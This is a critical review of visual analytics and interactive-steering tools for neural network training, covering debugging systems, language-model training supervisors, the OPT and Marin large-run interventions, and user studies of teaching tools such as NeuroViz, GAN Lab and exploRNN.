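With the exponential, an image that raises *y* from 5 to 10 multiplies the variance by about 150, and the network may draw enormous random numbers. With softplus, the variance only doubles. After the switch to softplus, the failures stopped, even though the data presumably still contained other brightly coloured images.

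The final change is much stronger evidence for the expert's explanation than anything on the screen, because the fault disappeared when he altered the suspected step. But Liu and colleagues don't report how long the successful run lasted or whether he repeated it from other random starts. The previous failure took 300,000 updates to appear, so a shorter run would prove little. The result also doesn't show that softplus was the only fix. The expert had previously limited the size of gradients or weights, which sometimes prevented such failures but slowed training. He also noticed a group of lines in the activation chart that had fallen steadily since the start of training, but the eventual diagnosis doesn't explain them.

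### Two puzzles about adversarial training

Another expert used DGMTracker to understand known problems with generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator, which produces images, against a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an image is real.

The expert knew that the loss function in the original GAN paper tends to stall training, but not why. In his network of 5.48 million weights, the discriminator's loss stopped changing within a few updates. By update 8, the gradients had vanished even in the discriminator's last layer. The generated images were still so poor that they were easy to tell from real ones, and the discriminator's output was close to 0 for generated images and close to 1 for real ones. The original loss contains the term log(1 − *D*), where *D* is the discriminator's output for a generated image. If the discriminator turns its final score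 into a probability with the usual sigmoid function, the gradient of this term with respect to the score has size *D*. As the discriminator gets better at recognizing generated images, *D* approaches 0, and the generator receives almost no gradient to learn from.

The second puzzle was why the Wasserstein GAN, a newer type, trains unstably with Adam. This popular optimiser updates each weight using a running mean of its gradients. At update 4,441, many gradients in the discriminator's first layer suddenly changed sign, but their running means did not. With a common setting, the new mean is 0.9 times the old mean plus 0.1 times the new gradient. If the old mean is 1 and the new gradient is −2, the new mean is 0.7, so Adam still lowers the weight, although the current gradient alone would raise it.

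The expert checked this by multiplying each weight's change by its current gradient. Plain gradient descent never makes this product positive. Adam often made it positive, while RMSprop, a similar optimiser without Adam's running mean of gradients, almost never did. The similarity between the two optimisers makes this a fairly good comparison. However, steps in the wrong direction are a normal side effect of smoothing, and the expert offered no measurements for his view that sudden reversals are rarer in ordinary classifiers. The explanation also doesn't cover why the gradients reversed.

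Both cases improved the expert's understanding but led to no new remedy, since other researchers had already recommended a different loss and RMSprop. The more recent *Evolution of Discriminator and Generator Gradients in GAN Training* (2025) describes training as a progression from fitting to collapse and derives a metric from the two networks' gradients.

### Filters and images that change together

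Liu, Cui and colleagues (2018) designed *DeepTracker* to connect odd moments in training with the filters that changed and the images affected. They tested it on ResNet-50, a network with 50 layers of weights, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs. Saving everything at each of the run's roughly 1.2 million updates would have produced petabytes of data, so they recorded weights, gradients and validation results every 1,600 updates, which came to about a terabyte. They did not record activations.

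At each record, DeepTracker stores a one for every validation image the network classifies correctly and a zero for every image it gets wrong. It flags an image when this value changes after staying the same for a chosen number of records, or changes and then stays the same for that long. A class's score at each record is the number of its images that are flagged. If 40 of the 50 mushroom images are flagged at once, the score is 40, even if overall accuracy barely changes. DeepTracker then finds the filters that changed most at that record and displays them in a grid of layers and classes, so the user can see which filters recur.

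The clearest discovery, which didn't need this grid, was that two of the 64 filters in the first layer never changed during the run. When the experts set those filters' weights to zero, the network performed as well as before, whereas switching off randomly chosen filters in the same layer led to a few thousand more mistakes on the 50,000 validation images. This comparison is convincing evidence that the two filters were useless, and the experts removed them from the design. They suspected that a high initial learning rate had caused the problem, but Liu and colleagues don't report the run with a lower initial rate that would be needed to test this.

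The grid also showed two filters changing sharply at two moments when many images of gongs flipped, both within a period when the network recognized gongs relatively well. The experts suspected that these filters were important for recognizing gongs, but switching them off changed neither the overall accuracy nor the accuracy on gongs.

Such coincidences are easy to find among thousands of filters, 1,000 classes and hundreds of records. The records are 1,600 updates apart, so they can't show whether the filters changed before the images flipped or whether something else caused both. For example, nearly all the mushroom images flipped around the time of a scheduled cut in the learning rate, which affects every filter. The negative result doesn't prove that the two filters never mattered for gongs. ResNets can lose whole layers with little damage, so other filters may have compensated for the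 two in the finished network.

The images also sometimes suggested explanations. The mushrooms that the network always misclassified were white or orange, while the ones it recognized were red, so the experts concluded that it relied on colour. They could have tested this by recolouring the photographs. They also noticed that some classes were easy from the start while others stayed hard throughout. They proposed giving less training time to the easy ones but didn't try it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a gap between finding patterns and speeding up training. One expert wanted the displays to run live so that users could stop a bad run early.

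### Measuring how well units separate classes

*Evolutionary Visual Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhong, Xie and colleagues, 2017) presents Deep View, a system intended to reveal units that fail to distinguish classes and layers that respond too rarely or too often. The paper defines two measures for this and plots them by layer and epoch.

The first is discriminability. Deep View takes samples of a unit's activations for two classes, α and β, and calculates

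distance = √[(α₁ − β₁)² + (α₂ − β₂)² + …]

The unit's discriminability is the average distance over all pairs of classes. Suppose its activations are 0.1 and 0.2 for two cats and 0.8 and 0.9 for two dogs. Both differences are 0.7, so the distance is 0.99. A unit with the same activations for cats and dogs would score zero.

The second measure is density. For each image, Deep View averages the unit's activations over all positions, sets negative averages to 0 and averages above 1 to 1, and then takes the mean over all images. For example, averages of −0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 3 become 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, so the density is 0.4.

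DeepEyes's perplexity does not depend on the strength of a response, but both of these measures do. Doubling the activations in the example doubles the discriminability to 1.98, although the unit separates cats from dogs no better than before. When an expert studying batch normalization added it to several networks, the discriminability of some layers initially fell. He suspected that the rescaling had distorted the measure.

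The main case compared variants of a small CIFAR-10 classifier that had an accuracy of 80.2%. A much wider version had layers with densities of 0.006 or less, and most units in one layer were dead. One expert took this as a sign that the network would overfit. It began to overfit after epoch 40 and finished with an accuracy of 77.8%. Another expert, who was studying batch normalization, added it to the sparse layer and retrained the network. The layer's density rose, and the network's accuracy reached 82.4%.

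An early warning of overfitting would be a good reason to watch a run live. But the expert who made this prediction also expected a deeper network to overfit because its densities were too high, and Zhong and colleagues give no thresholds that would let somebody else make the same prediction. The retraining doesn't establish the cause either, because batch normalization also fixed the stuck classifier in CNNVis and added more than two points to another Deep View network with a different fault. Zhong and colleagues also trained the original classifier with batch normalization but don't report its accuracy, which would show how much the method helps a network without sparse layers.

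The Deep View paper describes the system as real-time, but its case studies mostly cover complete runs, and it doesn't report how long the measures take to compute. Both experts in the case studies were co-authors of the paper.

### Asking a running program new questions

Users can analyze only the data that somebody thought to record. If the loss isn't falling and the program logs only loss and accuracy, the user has to stop it, add code to log the gradients and start again. If the user then needs to see the weights too, they have to repeat the process. TensorWatch is a general tool that works during training to avoid these restarts. Shah, Fernandez and Drucker (2019) note in *A System for Real-Time Interactive Analysis of Deep Learning Training* that training ResNet-50 took 14 days on one graphics processor of the time, so a late restart could waste many days of training.

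The programmer adds a small component, called an agent, to the training program and gives it access to variables such as the network and the current batch. The program notifies the agent of events, such as the end of a batch or epoch. While training runs, the user can send the agent a query from a notebook that specifies an event and a calculation. The agent performs the calculation every time that event occurs and sends back the results for plotting.

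A calculation can include a "map" step, which transforms each value, and a "reduce" step, which combines the results. With gradients of 0.02, −0.04 and 0.03, the map step can remove the minus sign and the reduce step can then average the sizes to 0.03. Microsoft Research's *Microsoft makes AI debugging and visualization tool TensorWatch open source* calls this approach "lazy logging" and gives a similar example, a bar chart of the mean gradient in each layer after every batch. Queries can also return images. In PyPI's *Interactive Realtime Debugging and Visualization for AI*, the user samples pairs of input and output images from a network while it learns to reconstruct pictures of fruit.

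Exposing a variable to the agent adds almost no overhead until someone queries it. But the agent performs the calculations inside the training program, so a demanding query can slow training. The programmer must also choose beforehand which variables to expose, though exposing the whole network covers most needs.

The more serious limit is that a new query can't recover earlier values unless the program saved them. In one of Shah and colleagues' scenarios, a user who suspects vanishing gradients wants to see how the weights have grown and how they were distributed at the start. If he asks at epoch 5, TensorWatch can show how the weights change from then on, but it can't show unsaved starting weights. Live queries would also have come too late for the autoencoder, whose loss became NaN only 13 updates after the first spike.

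DGMTracker saves only the loss, weights and random seeds for each snapshot, and recomputes activations and gradients when the user asks for them. It also limits how many snapshots it keeps, for example the latest 1,000 plus 2,000 important earlier ones. The autoencoder's full history would have taken more than 5 terabytes, at 250 megabytes for each of over 20,000 snapshots. This approach reduced the record to 6.25 gigabytes, and users can still ask new questions about any saved snapshot.

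The two approaches would work well together, with live queries for faults that develop slowly and saved weights for sudden ones. Shah and colleagues illustrate TensorWatch with scenarios and a demonstration on MNIST, but they don't test whether it helps people find faults faster. The experts who worked on DGMTracker also wanted live analysis because generative networks can take days to train. *Progressive Monitoring of Generative Model Training Evolution* (Prasad, Vilanova and Pezzotti, 2024), which shares two authors with DeepEyes, later addresses that problem.

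## How can a person change a training run that is already under way?

A person can apply inner result control while training continues or after restarting from a checkpoint. Both can have the same effect on the weights, so how each kind of change affects the calculation matters most.

### What each change does

Lowering the learning rate is the most common remedy. Suppose a network has a single weight *w* and its loss is 5*w*². The gradient is 10*w*, so each update gives

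new *w* = *w* − learning rate × 10*w* = (1 − 10 × learning rate) × *w*

In the table, *w* starts at 1 with a learning rate of 0.25, and somebody halves the rate after the fourth update. At 0.25, every update multiplies *w* by −1.5, so the weight jumps over the minimum at zero and lands further away than it started. Halving the rate to 0.125 changes the multiplier to −0.25, so the weight still overshoots but lands much closer to zero than it started.

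| Update | Learning rate | *w* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −1.5 | 11.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 25.31 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −3.375 | 56.95 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 5.063 | 128.14 |
| 5 | 0.125 | −1.266 | 8.01 |
| 6 | 0.125 | 0.316 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.125 | −0.079 | 0.03 |

Training converges here at any rate below 0.2, but real networks have many weights, and the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. Suppose a second weight *v* adds 0.05*v*² to the loss. Lowering the rate from 0.25 to 0.125 lets *w* converge, but it also raises the number of updates *v* needs to halve from about 27 to about 55. A person who lowers the rate every time the loss wobbles may therefore end up with a stable but very slow run.

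Gradient clipping limits the size of a step without changing its direction. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 4), its length is 5, and a clipping threshold of 1 shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). In the example with one weight, with a threshold of 1 and a learning rate of 0.25, no update can move *w* by more than 0.25, so the loss can't explode. But the learning rate is still too high, so if *w* reaches 0.1, the next update takes it to −0.15, the one after that takes it back to 0.1, and this repeats forever.

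When a person freezes a layer, the program stops updating its weights. This saves only part of the computation, because the layer still has to process every image. A frozen layer also can't adapt if the rest of the network later needs different output from it.

Adding a unit to a layer also adds weights to the next layer. A ninth filter in the first layer of the digit classifier would need 10 weights, and each of the sixteen filters in the second layer would need nine more to process its output, 154 in total. If all of them start at random values, the network's predictions change at once. If the 144 in the second layer start at zero, the predictions stay the same at first and training brings the new filter in gradually. Removing a filter whose activations are always zero also leaves the predictions unchanged.

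New training data changes the loss that the program is minimizing. A jump in the training curve afterwards may only mean that the new examples are harder, so the user needs an unchanged validation set to judge the effect.

Returning to a checkpoint discards every update since then. It also allows branching, where training continues from the same checkpoint in two or more ways. Branches make good comparisons because they share all training up to the checkpoint. *LLM-ALSO* (2026) uses branching in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error from rewards. A language model proposes changes to the rewards. The method trains each proposal briefly from the same checkpoint, alongside a branch with no change, and uses a fixed rule to choose which branch to keep. Three proposals would therefore require four short runs for every stretch of training kept. Short trials also favour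 changes that help quickly. After ten updates, halving the rate in the example would seem purely beneficial, because the harm to *v* takes longer to matter.

### Clicking on filters in ReVACNN

*ReVACNN* (Chung, Suh and colleagues, 2016) was one of the first systems that let people change a network during training by interacting with a diagram of it. Its first version trains a small convolutional network in a web browser and draws each filter as a node. A node jitters more when its filter's gradients are larger, which shows the user which filters are still learning. The user can add or remove filters and layers by clicking, change settings such as the learning rate and batch size, and open a t-SNE map of the filters in any layer.

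One use case compares these maps at two points in a CIFAR-10 run. At epoch 30, when accuracy was 32%, the filters formed clusters, and at epoch 120, when it was 78%, they were spread evenly. Filters in poorly trained networks also tended to respond to a single colour. Chung and colleagues infer that a well-trained network has diverse filters. This is plausible, but the accuracy curve already distinguished the two states, and a t-SNE map of about 20 points is weak evidence for any conclusion about clusters. The map would be more useful if it showed a problem before the accuracy curve did, but they did not test this.

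In their steering example, Chung and colleagues trained a network with 20 filters in each of three layers, and its training loss fell well below 1.19. The loss of a network with one more filter in the third layer never got below 1.48. They then trained the smaller network for 15 epochs, until its loss levelled off, and added the extra filter by hand. The enlarged network kept its relatively low loss and was sometimes slightly more accurate. They conclude that the larger network is easier to train this way than from scratch.

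The conclusion is doubtful. One extra filter among 61 is unlikely to make a network so much harder to train, and because the paper describes only one run of each design, an unlucky random start would explain the difference just as well. The enlarged network also inherited its low loss from the smaller one. The case does show that a user can add a filter without ruining a run, but showing a benefit would have required training the original network for equally long and comparing the two.

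Later in 2016, Chung, Park and colleagues presented a second version, built on the Keras library, that can also freeze filters and layers. They froze the first convolutional layer at epoch 6, when the map of its gradients looked stable, and every later epoch took at least four seconds less. This speedup is the only benefit of steering they measured. They write that performance did not suffer significantly but give no accuracy for the frozen network. The missing accuracy figure matters because a layer can look stable before it has finished learning, as the histograms in DeepEyes illustrate.

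The second paper also says users can move filters on the t-SNE map to escape bad solutions, but it doesn't explain how this changes the weights or report a result. How it would work isn't obvious, because t-SNE turns weights into positions and has no inverse, so many sets of weights could match the spot where the user drops a filter. *Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)* (2025) describes a similar method in which users drag the points for data items. The tool treats the new arrangement as a goal for further training and balances it against what the network has learned from the data. It doesn't need an inverse because gradient descent adjusts the weights to produce roughly the arrangement the user wants.

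### How a command reaches a running program

One reason to change a training run while it is under way is that restarting it wastes time. *LiveTune* (2023), a tool for changing settings in a running program, saved up to 60 seconds and 5.4 kilojoules per change in its developers' tests. That is only 1.5 watt-hours, so for small jobs the convenience probably matters more than the energy saved. On a shared cluster, a restarted job may also have to queue again.

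*Interactive Training* (Zhang, Lu and Deng, 2025) describes a more general system built on Trainer, the class many people use to train models with Hugging Face's Transformers library. The user wraps the class with an imported helper function and leaves the rest of the training script unchanged.

To change the learning rate to 0.00001, for example, the user enters the new value on the dashboard. This is a web page with live plots of measures such as the loss and the size of the gradient, and control panels for the optimiser, model, checkpoints and dataset. The dashboard sends the command to a control server, a program that passes messages between users and the training run. The server puts the command in a queue, and after the current gradient step, a callback in the training program retrieves it and changes the learning rate. Other callbacks pause the run, save and load checkpoints, and send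 measurements back for plotting.

Users can also reset a layer, change its dropout, request an evaluation, add training data or change the proportions of the datasets. Scripts and language models can send the same commands without the dashboard. A console logs every command and the program's response. When a user returns to an old checkpoint, the software can start a new branch with its own history, and the dashboard plots the branches together.

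### Three cases and their baselines

In the first case, Zhang, Lu and Deng fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on a collection of Wikipedia articles called WikiText-2. The baseline run lowered the learning rate steadily from 0.00001 to zero. In the other run, a human expert watched the dashboard and adjusted the rate, for example lowering it when the training loss began to oscillate. The expert's run reached a lower validation loss.

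The baseline is a single schedule, and the paper doesn't say that anyone tuned it, so another fixed schedule might have done as well as the expert. The paper also mentions no repeated runs or separate test data, although the dashboard shows validation loss to the person steering. A simple check would be to replay the expert's schedule from several new random starts, without any intervention. If it still beat the baseline, the improvement would be due more to the schedule than to the expert's reactions to this particular run.

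In the second case, o4-mini, a language model from OpenAI, replaced the expert. The researchers deliberately started training at a learning rate of 0.005, 500 times the first baseline's initial rate, and switched off the automatic schedule. At each step, o4-mini received the history of losses and learning rates and chose whether to double, halve or keep the rate. It lowered the rate and the run recovered, while the comparison run stayed at 0.005 and converged poorly.

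That comparison run is bad by design, and hardly anyone would let such a run continue. The prompt also told o4-mini that the learning rate needed adjusting, which was most of the diagnosis. A rule that halves the rate whenever the loss stops falling would also bring it from 0.005 to just under 0.00001, in nine halvings. The case shows that a language model can operate the controls, but it does not test how well the model chooses interventions.

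In the third case, people update the training data. NeuralOS is a model that imitates a computer's desktop by predicting the next screen image from the user's mouse and keyboard input. After it had trained for two months on scripted sessions, the researchers put it online, collected 746 demonstrations from real users over 14 days (88,000 transitions between images) and fed them into a continuous fine-tuning run. They also kept uploading new checkpoints, so visitors always used a recent version. Afterwards the model could usually open the Firefox browser, which it had mostly failed to do before, and it got better at creating folders.

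The evidence consists of example screens, with no success rates. The improvement probably comes from the new data, since real users often opened Firefox. The researchers did not compare live updates with waiting 14 days and fine-tuning once on all 746 demonstrations, so it is unclear whether updating live produced a better model. Live updates did get improvements to users sooner, which is an advantage for a model already in use.

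### Harder tests for an automated supervisor

*AI Training Manager* (Rao and Advani, 2026) tested a language model as supervisor more thoroughly, with three random starts per condition. The model receives measurements from the run and proposes changes to a fixed list of settings, and an ordinary program rejects any change that exceeds preset limits. Training continues while the model generates its proposals.

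They first made a small language model overfit by training it on 2,000 children's stories instead of 20,000. Its final validation loss was 1.971 without the manager and 0.900 with it, compared with 0.663 for the model trained on all 20,000 stories. The manager intervened nine times in 57 requests, mainly to increase dropout and weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero) and to lower the learning rate.

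In the other experiment, Rao and Advani trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. They gave the training run settings that were either too aggressive or too cautious, and measured success in new episodes that the manager never saw.

| Starting settings | Success without manager | Success with manager |
|---|---|---|
| Too aggressive | 12.1% | 76.4% |
| Too cautious | 41.3% | 70.5% |
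| Sensible | 69.5% | Not tested |

This result is more impressive than the o4-mini case because the same instructions led to opposite corrections. The manager lowered the main learning rate in the aggressive runs and raised it in the cautious ones, so a rule that can only halve the rate would have failed on the cautious runs. But the researchers created the faults themselves, and they compared the manager only with uncorrected runs, not with simple automatic rules. They acknowledge that early stopping could also have limited the overfitting, and that a purpose-built rule is simpler and probably more reliable when the fault is known in advance.

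In a further run with aggressive settings, Rao and Advani hid the manager's earlier decisions from it. It then intervened at all 24 opportunities, compared with an average of 14 before, and repeated the same corrections before the earlier ones could take effect. Success fell to 65.6%, though this was a single run. People who adjust training by watching a noisy curve could easily make the same mistake.

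Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Training 2*, extend the earlier system to other training programs. The programmer declares which settings may change and within what range, and requested changes wait until the program can apply them safely. In each of five demonstrations, the first round ran without a language model. GPT-5.5 then supervised seven or ten more rounds, each with a new network and a summary of the earlier rounds. In the demonstration that trained a classifier of film reviews, the best validation loss fell from 0.354 to 0.220. The researchers say that the scores are not controlled comparisons. Even if all eleven rounds were equally good on average, the best of the last ten would beat the first in ten cases out of eleven. GPT-5.5 also chose the starting settings for each round it supervised, so the scores reflect both its planning between runs (outer result control)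 and its interventions during them.

### What engineers changed in two large runs

People often intervened in large training runs before these tools existed. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, on 992 graphics processors. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones. In a manual restart, engineers paused the run, removed the faulty machines and resumed from the last checkpoint. These restarts were not meant to change the training.

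When the loss diverged, rising sharply, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with a lower learning rate, which let the run recover. They chose the checkpoint using two warning signs, the size of the last layer's activations and the loss scale. The loss scale is a factor by which the program multiplies the loss so that very small gradients don't round to zero. The program lowers this factor when numbers get too large to store, and it tended to collapse when the loss diverged. The engineers therefore picked checkpoints where the factor was still at least 1 and the activations shrank afterwards.

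Early in the run they also cut the clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.3, which helped with stability. They tried switching from the AdamW optimiser to plain gradient descent, but progress stalled, so they switched back. Resetting the loss scale fixed only some of the divergences.

A run from 2025 has an even more detailed public record. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, trained a language model with 32 billion weights. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), one researcher kept the run going on most days. Marin's retrospective describes a policy of starting early, measuring a lot and making changes as evidence arrives. The main problem was a series of spikes in the loss.

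| Update | Change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 56,400 | Clipping threshold cut from 1.0 to 0.2 | Spikes continued |
| 72,200 | Limit on unusually large updates | Spikes continued, perhaps smaller |
| 80,000, first branch | Optimiser's stored numbers rebuilt | Stable for a few thousand updates, then more spikes |
| 80,000, second branch | Different optimiser (Muon) | Promising at first, then the loss rose |
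| 80,000, third branch | QK-Norm added to the network | Short rise in the loss, then no more spikes |

QK-Norm changes the network's design. Language models of this kind compare words by multiplying lists of numbers called queries and keys, and QK-Norm rescales these lists so that the products can't grow out of control. The modified network started from the existing weights and caught up within about 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 6.5 billion according to Marin's earlier log. That is about 200 to 300 updates, at roughly 33.6 million tokens per update.

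This is better evidence than most of the case studies above because all three branches started from the same checkpoint. Two soon failed, and the third stayed free of spikes for another 80,000 updates. The learning rates also differed between branches, but an improvement of that size and duration is unlikely to be due to chance. A better initial design might have made the rescue unnecessary, and Marin concedes that testing QK-Norm earlier would have saved time and computing power.

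The Marin team had to go back again to redo the last phase of training, in which the learning rate falls and the model trains on better data. The first attempt produced a model that did unexpectedly badly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the team discovered that test problems had accidentally been included in the training data in a different format. Near update 190,000, the training loss had also shifted while the validation loss stayed level, which suggested that the data was poorly shuffled. The team restarted from update 160,000 with a better shuffling method and cleaner mathematics data, and the GSM8K score rose from 54.7% to 69.1%. The discarded attempt had used 1.07 trillion tokens, a sixth as many as went into training the final model.

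In both runs, the engineers based these decisions mainly on benchmark scores and a few curves, such as the loss and the sizes of gradients, updates or activations. Neither account mentions maps of embeddings or pictures of individual units.

### Can anyone repeat a steered run?

Zhang, Lu and Deng acknowledge that two experts may steer the same run differently and end up with different networks. They reply that their software logs every command so that others can replay it, and that large runs already involve a lot of expert intervention. They cite OPT's 35 manual restarts and hand-picked checkpoints, but the checkpoints are much better evidence of such intervention than the restarts, which were due to broken hardware.

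Meta AI released its full logbook for OPT-175B, and Marin records settings, code versions, datasets and measurements for every step of its experiments. But a list of commands is not enough to replay a run exactly, which also requires the same initial weights, data order, random numbers and software. The command format in *Interactive Training* includes the clock time but not the update number. If somebody replays the first example on a computer that is twice as fast and cuts the learning rate at the same clock time, the cut comes after eight updates instead of four, when *w* is 25.6 instead of 5.06. *Interactive Training 2* helps by keeping requests, results and measurements in one ordered journal, but the published journals leave out the hardware and the measurements for individual steps.

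Marin's contaminated mathematics data show how a good log can still mislead. The team had already corrected the code that prepared the data, but the cluster kept using a stored copy from before the correction. Anyone who reran the corrected code would get clean data and a different network. The limit on large updates was also accidentally off for several thousand updates before the worst spikes. A reliable log therefore has to record what the program actually did, including unintended changes.

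A perfect replay of a training run, including the expert's changes, would reproduce one network. That is useful for checking a result or finding a bug, but it wouldn't show that the expert's judgement helps in general. With a different random start, the loss might begin to oscillate 500 updates later, and a replayed cut in the learning rate would come too early. To test the expert's judgement, researchers would need several experts, each steering several new runs without knowing how the earlier ones ended.

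## Do these tools improve people's understanding of training?

Suppose a student watches the digit classifier train on a live display and notices that three filters in the second layer have died. Afterwards she may feel that she understands training better, and she may have found the display easy to use. She may also be able to answer questions about the run correctly, such as which layer the dead filters are in. A harder test is to ask her what the network will do, for example how many more images it will misread if somebody removes those filters. (None, because their activations were already zero.)

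A person can achieve any of these four outcomes without the others. For example, a smooth animation might leave a student confident but wrong. Feelings and usability are much easier to measure, because a questionnaire takes a few minutes and nobody has to work out the right answers. *A Survey of Human-Centered Evaluations in Human-Centered Machine Learning* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 67 papers that had evaluated interactive machine learning systems with people. It found that 90% reported qualitative results, but only 37% reported quantitative measurements of the people involved. The survey left out papers with no user evaluation, so the share reporting such measurements is presumably lower across the whole field.

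The answer also depends on what people are supposed to understand. DeepEyes and DGMTracker are for experts who want to know what is happening in a particular training run. Most studies with larger groups are of teaching tools, which use a small network to explain how training works in general.

### NeuroViz and six other tools

NeuroViz is a teaching tool from May 2026 that trains small networks in a web browser. On a diagram of the network, green pulses show activations moving forward and red pulses show gradients moving back. Each weight changes when the red pulse reaches its neuron. The user can pause the run or read the current equation for any neuron.

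Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026) compared *NeuroViz* with six established tools. Like NeuroViz, TensorFlow Playground trains small networks live, using simple sets of points, and GAN Lab does the same for generative adversarial networks. Netron draws diagrams of a network's layers. CNN Explainer, LLM Visualization and Transformer Explainer mainly show how trained networks process an input. Thirty-one graduate students who had already learned about neural networks in their courses explored each tool for five to seven minutes without set tasks, then filled in a questionnaire about all the tools.

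| Tool | Usability (0–100) | Workload (1–5, lower is better) | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroViz | 80.97 | 1.68 | 4.20 |
| TensorFlow Playground | 77.82 | 1.75 | 3.93 |
| LLM Visualization | 67.18 | 2.11 | 3.85 |
| Transformer Explainer | 66.85 | 2.15 | 3.89 |
| CNN Explainer | 65.48 | 2.27 | 3.94 |
| GAN Lab | 64.92 | 2.19 | 3.82 |
| Netron | 59.76 | 2.38 | 3.63 |

The usability score comes from the System Usability Scale, a standard set of ten statements. In its usual form, moving one answer by one step changes the score by 2.5 points, so NeuroViz's lead of 3.15 points over TensorFlow Playground equals little more than one step on one statement. A gap at least this large would appear nearly half the time even if the students found both tools equally usable (p = 0.455). The tools did not differ significantly on workload or trust either.

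The other comparisons need a correction because Sharma and Rawassizadeh ran six tests on each measure. If the tools were all equal, six independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 26% of the time. The Bonferroni correction compensates by either multiplying each p-value by six or dividing the 5% threshold by six, to 0.0083. They did both, which made their tests six times stricter than the correction requires. For example, the usability comparison with CNN Explainer had a p-value of 0.0016, or 0.0098 after correction. That is well under 0.05, but they compared it with 0.0083 and counted it as not significant.

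By the paper's own standard for significance, NeuroViz was significantly more usable than four of the six tools and significantly more trusted than only one, Netron. Its workload was not significantly lower than that of any tool. With a single correction, NeuroViz was significantly more usable and less demanding than every tool except TensorFlow Playground, and the result for trust did not change. The paper therefore understates the evidence for lower workload. However, the comparisons with LLM Visualization and Transformer Explainer are weaker than they appear, because students rated those two tools in a separate phase of the study.

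Thirty of the students also ranked five of the tools. NeuroViz came first for usefulness and overall performance, and TensorFlow Playground came first for clarity and trustworthiness, all by small margins. Reported trust seems to depend a good deal on how the question is asked, since NeuroViz had the highest trust rating of all seven tools but came third in the trust ranking, behind TensorFlow Playground and CNN Explainer.

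NeuroViz scored 4.29 out of 5 for transparency. In response to a separate question, 19 of the 26 students who gave a clear answer (73%) said the tools had changed how transparent neural networks seemed to them. That question covered all the tools, so the answers don't show how much NeuroViz contributed.

None of the questions had a right answer, so the study measured students' opinions of the tools, not what they had learned. A test would be worthwhile because the animation could mislead students. Standard training programs compute all the gradients first and then update all the weights together. A student who sees the weights change as the red pulse passes might conclude that the last layer updates first and that the earlier layers' gradients depend on its new weights. She could make this mistake and still rate the display as perfectly clear, but one test question would reveal the mistake.

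The study also can't show that synchronized animation made NeuroViz popular. The tools differ in subject, layout and polish, and TensorFlow Playground did about as well without this feature. To test the animation's effect, Sharma and Rawassizadeh would have to compare NeuroViz with and without it. They plan a longer study of learning outcomes.

### Ratings and clicks in GAN Lab and CNN Explainer

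The evidence for earlier teaching tools is similar. In GAN Lab, the user trains a generator and a discriminator on points in a plane instead of images, and can change settings such as the learning rates during training. The generated points move towards the real ones, while a coloured background shows which regions the discriminator classifies as real.

*GAN Lab* (2018) illustrates the benefits with an invented engineer named Bob. Bob sees the generated points oscillate around the real ones and suspects that a learning rate is too high. He lowers the discriminator's rate, which makes the oscillation worse, so he restores it and lowers the generator's rate instead, and the oscillation subsides. The example shows how steering could teach somebody, since Bob makes a prediction, sees it fail and corrects it within minutes, but it isn't evidence that real users learn this way. The paper also leaves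 open whether behaviour seen with two-dimensional points would appear in the same way with images.

*How Does Visualization Help People Learn Deep Learning?* reports a study of GAN Lab by Kahng and Chau, who had both helped build the tool. Six students, five of them doctoral students, used it in sessions of about 50 minutes. On a seven-point scale, they rated it 6.0 for helping them understand the training process, 6.2 for the effects of the settings and 5.5 for what the generator does. They particularly liked changing settings during training, and several used this to try out ideas they already had. The study had only six volunteers, no comparison group and no test of what they learned, so the ratings show little more than that the students enjoyed the tool and thought it had helped.

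Kahng and Chau also analysed 20 weeks of clicks by 6,828 visitors to the website, concentrating on the 1,239 who clicked at least 25 times. Of these, 88% trained a network on a different set of points and 65% read the instructions. Only 22% trained one of the two networks while the other stayed fixed, and only 27% changed settings such as learning rates during training, a feature that the students in the small study had praised. Clicks measure engagement, and a visitor can click often without learning much.

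Kahng and Chau explain that they did not give people a test because modern networks are complex and partly random. Older studies of algorithm animations could ask questions with one correct answer, such as what a search tree looks like after inserting the number 17. Kahng and Chau suggest examining people's mental models instead, or checking whether people can go on to build a working network. It is hard to test people on how a new run will turn out, but many questions about training have definite answers. For instance, if only the discriminator trains, the generated points stay where they are, and a student who understands the roles of the generator and discriminator should be able to say so.

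CNN Explainer is less relevant to training because it shows how an already trained network classifies an image. *CNN Explainer* (2020) reports a study of 16 students, whose average ratings were above 6 out of 7 on everything except how easy the tool was to understand. The researchers' observations are more informative than the ratings, because many students looked first at an animation of a filter sliding across an image but said they understood the operation only after reading the annotations or opening the view with the formula. One said that the animation alone was not enough. The paper calls for a controlled experiment and notes that earlier research on teaching computer science found that animation does not automatically help. It may help when it prompts learners to predict what an algorithm will do.

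Newer tools have been evaluated in much the same way. *GNN101* (2024) presents a tool for learning about neural networks that process graphs. Participants thought aloud while exploring the tool and then rated it favourably.

### A test with right and wrong answers

Bäuerle, Albus and colleagues (2020) tested what people had learned from *exploRNN*, a tool that teaches people about recurrent networks. It trains a small network in the browser to continue a simple curve or a repeating string of letters, and shows the predictions, errors and flow of data during training. Users can change the learning rate, batch size, noise in the data and number of layers, or zoom in on the workings of a single layer.

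Bäuerle and colleagues randomly assigned 37 students near the end of a deep learning course to learn from either exploRNN (19 students) or a text with figures and formulas that contained the same information (18 students). The students decided when to stop, and both groups took a little over 40 minutes on average. They then answered 11 open questions, and an expert marked their answers against a prepared solution. Recall questions required facts and names, comprehension questions required explanations, and transfer questions required students to apply what they had learned to a new situation.

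| Measure | Text | exploRNN |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 79.75% | 63.25% |
| Comprehension | 65.00% | 65.50% |
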